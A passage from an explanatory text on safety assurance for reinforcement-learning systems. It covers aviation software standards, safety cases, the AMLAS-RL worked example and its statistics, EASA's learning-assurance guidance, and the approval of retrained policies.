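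Nearly every system has a backup, but this is weak evidence that backups explain the successes, because engineers add them to most dangerous machines, including ones that fail. The backups also differ greatly in strength. A pilot can take over an aircraft in a situation nobody foresaw, whereas an automatic checker can respond only to what its sensors and software recognise.

The sample is also biased, because companies publicise successful systems and have little reason to describe pilot projects they dropped. Showing that the four conditions explain the successes would require a comparable set of failures. The only withdrawal in the table, Waymo's, does not fit this explanation neatly, because the company had an elaborate simulator, an independent checker and hundreds of millions of miles of experience, and its cars still drove into construction zones.

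These systems show that reinforcement learning can work outside a simulator, but they mostly support Ray and colleagues' claim that it was not ready as an off-the-shelf solution. The tokamak policy needed a detailed plasma simulator. The two chiller plants used the same core algorithm, but engineers still had to work out limits for each one with the people who ran the building.

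## Safety cases, standards and regulators

A company can decide for itself when a learned policy is safe enough to cool its own data centre, but an aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator first. The standards that regulators rely on were designed for software written by people.

### Why conventional standards fit badly

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, dates from 2011. For software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, developers have to link system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that every requirement must lead to code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code that doesn't trace to a requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly.

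Suppose a cockpit system has to sound a warning if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. A programmer writes a line that compares the altitude with 500 and checks the wheels. A reviewer can find that line, and testers can run the program at 499 and 501 feet. Anyone who changes the line later knows which requirement to check again.

A learned policy has no line of code that implements a given safety requirement. One research agent for air traffic control uses about 8,320 numbers, called weights, to turn aircraft positions into instructions. The agent has to keep aircraft apart, but no identifiable group of weights implements that requirement, and a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that DO-178 and related standards are insufficient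 for such systems, because developers now shape behaviour through data instead of written requirements.

Zietsman also blames randomness, since some AI systems give different outputs for the same input. This objection is weaker for a frozen policy, which can always take its highest-scoring action, so engineers can repeat a test exactly. Generalising from the test is harder. A reviewer who has read the altitude comparison has good reason to expect a warning at 300 feet as well as at 499. If a neural network answers correctly at those two altitudes, the reviewer has much less reason to trust its answers in between.

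### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a *safety case*, the developer claims that a system is safe enough for a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. For a delivery vehicle in a warehouse, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The simulator behaves like the real warehouse | Recorded journeys compared with simulated ones |
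| In the simulator, the vehicle collides on at most one mission in ten | Results of 500 test missions |
| The vehicle runs the same policy that engineers tested | Version records |

Together, these claims support the conclusion that the real vehicle collides on at most one mission in ten. An assessor can dispute any of them separately. Another million simulated missions would strengthen the second claim but not the first.

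In 2018, Bragg and Habli outlined a general safety argument for reinforcement learning that relied on continuous monitoring and safe ways to switch a system into a fallback mode. In 2024, Sivakumar and colleagues wrote a safety case for the reinforcement learning component of a small experimental vehicle, but only after its developers had built it, when a missing requirement can mean retraining the policy.

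### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a method from the University of York for building the safety argument during development. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for systems that learn from labelled examples, to reinforcement learning. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument, and a failure can send the developers back to an earlier stage.

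The worked example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods in an arena with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The simulation runs in Safety-Gymnasium and closely resembles that benchmark's Goal task.

Stage 1, *scoping*, sets the boundaries of the argument. Engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the policy's job, then analyse the hazards. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. A total of about 20 steps in unsafe zones puts the cargo at substantial risk, and a collision endangers the people who have to retrieve the damaged vehicle. Imrie and colleagues derive three requirements:

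- The vehicle reaches its goal before the energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

In stage 2, engineers translate these into *safety requirements* for the learned component. This can take a lot of work for an image classifier, because a limit on collisions has to become a limit on how many pedestrians the classifier misses. The vehicle's policy controls every movement, so its requirements stay the same. They apply to whole journeys because few single actions are safe or unsafe on their own. Engineers also flag requirements that conflict with the task, such as the limit on unsafe zones, which may rule out the shortest route.

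Stage 3 covers data. Under AMLAS, developers check a data set for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. A policy that learns in a simulator generates its own data, so Imrie and colleagues apply the same four tests to the simulator and the training procedure. The simulated sensors must match the real ones, the physics must be right, the simulator must cover the operating environment, and the policy must encounter enough different situations in training.

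This stage produces three plans. The training plan specifies 500 episodes with objects in random positions. An episode may last 500 steps, twice what the energy supply allows, so that the policy explores more. The internal test plan specifies 1,000 random missions. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, so they can't tune the policy to pass it.

In stage 4, *learning*, developers write the reward function, train one or more policies, and keep a log of their design choices. The vehicle's policy turns 48 sensor readings into two wheel speeds. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal, with penalties of 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. It passed the internal tests and went to the other team.

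Stage 5 is *verification*. The second team ran 500 random missions, and another 250 that started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 missions to build a simplified model of how the vehicle's remaining energy and distance from hazards change. A program called a model checker then calculated the probability of each outcome in that model.

| Measure | Requirement | Internal test | Random missions | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
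|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collides | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy generally meets its requirements but fails two of them when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to stage 3 to reconsider the plans.

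The example therefore never reaches stage 6, *deployment*, in which engineers test the policy as part of the whole system. They would also log the sequence of states before each failure, since the decisive mistake may come many steps earlier. Imrie and colleagues describe a policy that learned to drive everywhere in reverse. The policy loses no reward for this in the simulator, but driving in reverse could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries its load. If these tests revealed a fault, the team might add a shield to override unsafe actions.

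### What the vehicle's results can support

The collision result is the strongest. The 500 random missions had 27 collisions, so the true rate is below about 7.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For starts near the obstacle, the same calculation gives a limit of about 11 per cent, so those tests do not show that the policy meets the requirement there.

The evidence that the policy reaches the goal often enough is much weaker. A policy with a true success rate of 59 per cent, just below the requirement, would score at least 60.8 per cent in about one in five sets of 500 missions. If the policy kept succeeding at the observed rate, it would take about 10,000 missions to show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is above 60 per cent. The lower score near the obstacle could also be due to chance.

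The tests provide little evidence on the limit on unsafe zones, because the requirement applies to each mission and the results are averages. With an average of 15.51 steps, up to 74 per cent of missions could have exceeded 20 steps, if each of those missions spent 21 steps in the zones and the others spent none. The benchmarks' average costs have the same weakness. The team could fix it by counting the missions that exceeded the limit.

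Model checking adds less assurance than it seems to. It analyses a simplified model rather than the neural network itself, and that model's probabilities come from the same simulator, so any errors in the simulator carry over to the model.

The paper also shows how easily errors enter when people turn requirements into formulas. As printed, the model-checking conditions swap the codes for reaching the goal and colliding, so they would require a collision on at least 60 per cent of missions. The printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. The results suggest that the programs were correct, but an assessor would have to check the code. The internal collision rate of 7.56 per cent is also odd, because 1,000 missions can only give multiples of 0.1 per cent.

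A benchmark-like task was still useful because engineers had to choose numerical requirements before training, and a second team could look for weaknesses without risking a vehicle. On about a third of random missions, the vehicle neither arrived nor collided. Successful missions used only 89 units of energy on average, so many of these failures probably happen because the vehicle gets stuck or circles, rather than because the journey is slightly too long. Developers can easily investigate this in a simulator.

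But the example assumes that Safety-Gymnasium reproduces the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. It therefore has no sim-to-real gap and needs no evidence that the simulator matches reality, which would be the hardest claim to support in a real safety case. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot trained in a simulator, which would be more informative because they would have to produce that evidence.

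### Europe's guidance for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an alternative to tracing code and has set out its thinking in non-binding concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covered machine learning that assists people or works with them. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, advanced automation and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge).

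EASA sorts systems by how much they leave to people. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Do not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Supplies information or helps with a decision | Make the decisions |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions | Oversee it |
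| 3 | Operates largely by itself | Intervene little or not at all |

EASA's central idea is *learning assurance*, which covers everything developers do to find and correct errors in the learning process. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of Proposed Issue 03, explains that developers declare the conditions in which the system will work and gather evidence about its behaviour within them. The declared conditions act as a "proxy" for the missing links between requirements and code. EASA does not expect anyone to check every possible behaviour.

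EASA uses two terms for these conditions. The *operational domain* describes the whole system's surroundings, and the *operational design domain* describes in finer detail what the learned component has to handle. For the cart in the section on safety filters, the operational domain might include wet and dry floors. The operational design domain would express those conditions as a range of braking strengths, such as 1.5 to 2 m/s², and state how often each value occurs. Developers have to trace the operational design domain to the operational domain. An assessor could then ask whether training covered the whole range, and what the cart does on ice.

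EASA's W-shaped development process extends the V-shaped process of conventional engineering, which has requirements down one side and the matching tests up the other. EASA adds phases for managing data, training the model and verifying what it learned, before engineers install the model and test it again.

According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA wants applicants to verify the model against a formal specification and show that it is stable throughout its operational design domain, including in rare cases. Applicants must also provide a numerical bound on *generalisation*, meaning how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than in training. Test results alone do not meet these objectives, because tests cannot cover a very large set of inputs.

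A generalisation bound is particularly hard to give for reinforcement learning. The diabetes policies described earlier did worse on unfamiliar patients, and an applicant would have to bound that drop in performance in advance. A policy's own actions also determine which inputs it receives next.

Another problem at Level 3 is that there may be nobody watching the system. The unofficial summary describes two solutions. A person can oversee the system remotely and step in when it raises an alert, or developers can build a separate system to oversee it. The second option resembles a safety filter, and would share a filter's main weakness if it relied on the same sensors as the policy.

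Proposed Issue 03 would also give credit for safety gains, whereas regulators normally consider only what happens when a system fails. An applicant who shows that a system makes flying safer overall could be allowed to meet an assurance level one step lower than otherwise required, except where failure would be catastrophic. This could help a learned policy that prevents many ordinary accidents, but the applicant would still have to measure the benefit, which is slow because accidents are rare.

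Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives without specifying tools or methods to meet them. They propose a method for defining the operational design domain and apply it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but say it covers only some of the objectives and would not make a complete safety case.

### What followed, and the industry standard

Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA still listed it as a proposal in early December. EASA is developing its formal rules separately. Their terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base that work on Issue 02, so the rules closest to adoption rely on guidance that predates the extension to reinforcement learning.

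An industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also forthcoming. It covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. It comes from a joint committee formed in 2019 by EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and SAE International, an engineering association. EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard for industrial best practice in this area.

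When the committee opened a draft of the standard for comment in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives the end of December 2026. It also lists a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in ED-324, due six months later, so publishing the standard will not settle how to certify a learned policy of this kind.

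| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA's general AI rules | Proposed in November 2025, comments closed in March 2026, responses pending in September |
| EASA's rules for particular areas of aviation | A second proposal planned |
| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August, still a proposal |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning gap analysis for ED-324 | Draft, due 30 June 2027 |

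The dates for EASA's rules come from *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). According to Zietsman, ED-324 would require developers to show that the operational design domain is complete, trace a model to the data and training that produced it, and give statistical limits on its performance. These requirements are a sensible replacement for tracing code, but reinforcement learning complicates tracing a model to its data. The data behind a policy depend on the actions taken by earlier versions of that policy, so its history includes the simulator, the reward function and the whole course of training.

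Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, had already proposed requirements specific to reinforcement learning. They grade a system from D, where a failure only reduces safety margins that a person can restore, to A, where a failure could kill many people. An applicant at level A must also meet all the requirements for the lower levels. The requirements cover the choice of algorithm, how closely the simulated environment and aircraft match the real ones, which actions the policy may take, what could go wrong, and later updates.

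Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a circular problem. Developers cannot use these policies in real operations without a legal route, but until they do, researchers struggle to find out how far their simulators differ from reality.

### A trainee air traffic controller

Project Bluebird, a British research programme, might offer a way out of this circle. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages high-altitude air traffic over Britain. They have built a *digital twin* (a detailed simulation of a real system) of the airspace that NATS controls from its London centre. It draws on data from more than 20 million flights.

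An online case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes a policy trained in this simulation to tell aircraft to turn, climb or descend. The policy is rewarded for keeping aircraft safely apart and near their planned routes, and for not giving too many instructions or repeatedly reversing them.

The researchers have adapted the course that NATS uses to train human controllers, so that certified assessors can grade a program against the same standards of competence. So far, they have used it on programs that follow rules or solve optimisation problems. The case study describes a hypothetical near future in which the learned policy has also passed the course and enters a trial with live traffic. The policy and the systems it depends on are still in simulation.

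In the imagined trial, the policy is frozen and only makes recommendations. A human controller decides whether to follow each one and gives every instruction to pilots. A safety officer watches, and the system records every recommendation and response.

Judging a policy like a trainee lets assessors draw on what they already know about good controlling and notice dangerous habits that an average return would hide. But an exam with a limited number of exercises works for people partly because examiners know how human skill carries over to new situations. A learned policy's skill may not carry over the same way, as KataGo's hidden weakness showed. Passing the course would therefore be good evidence of ordinary competence but weak evidence about rare failures.

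A trainee can also explain a decision. If a policy recommends a sharp turn, the reason may be how its developers weighted route-keeping against separation years earlier, which does not help a controller who has seconds to decide. A sudden drop in the policy's forecast of future reward could serve as a warning, because it suggests that the situation is getting worse. However, a low forecast does not necessarily mean that a collision is likely, so researchers would first have to compare these forecasts with real outcomes.

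Supervision by a human controller is a weaker safeguard than it appears. People who mostly watch a reliable system lose track of the situation and may react too slowly when it fails. Asking them to read the system's explanations keeps them active but takes their attention from the traffic. EASA similarly says that putting a person "in the loop" does not by itself provide oversight.

Live data would also differ from the training data, which was complete and accurate. A real radar feed can be late or have gaps. If an aircraft's position is a minute old, the recommendation may be wrong without the policy detecting the error or the controller noticing it.

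Britain has no established route for approving such a policy. The Civil Aviation Authority has published AI guidance, but it is incomplete according to the case study, and there are no precedents for deciding when to start or stop such a trial. The imagined trial would help supply evidence for future rules. Running the trial first is reasonable, but it would need approval before those rules exist.

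### Learning after approval

Every approval applies to a particular version of a system. Aviation already has a standard, DO-330, that covers changes to the software tools engineers use for certification. If neither the tool nor its operating environment changes, the approval stands. If only the environment changes, the applicant has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, engineers analyse which parts of the old evidence still hold and redo the rest.

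That last step is hard for a learned policy. A programmer who changes ten lines of ordinary code can trace which requirements those lines affect. Retraining may alter every weight, so no part of the old evidence obviously still applies. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a retrained policy is a new one, which developers must certify again if safety depends on it. A policy that retrains every day, like the one in the chiller plants, could not operate under that rule.

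Medical-device regulation takes a less strict approach. Under a US Food and Drug Administration *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer defines in advance how an algorithm may change and what performance it must maintain. Changes outside the plan need a new submission.

Suppose a manufacturer of an insulin-dosing policy had a plan that allowed monthly retraining, as long as patients' glucose stayed in range at least 80 per cent of the time. A modest set of tests would catch an update that made average control much worse, but it would be far harder to catch one that caused a dangerous overdose on one day in 10,000. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 test days without an overdose to rule out that rate for each monthly update. A simulator could supply the days, but only if it reproduced whatever caused the overdoses.
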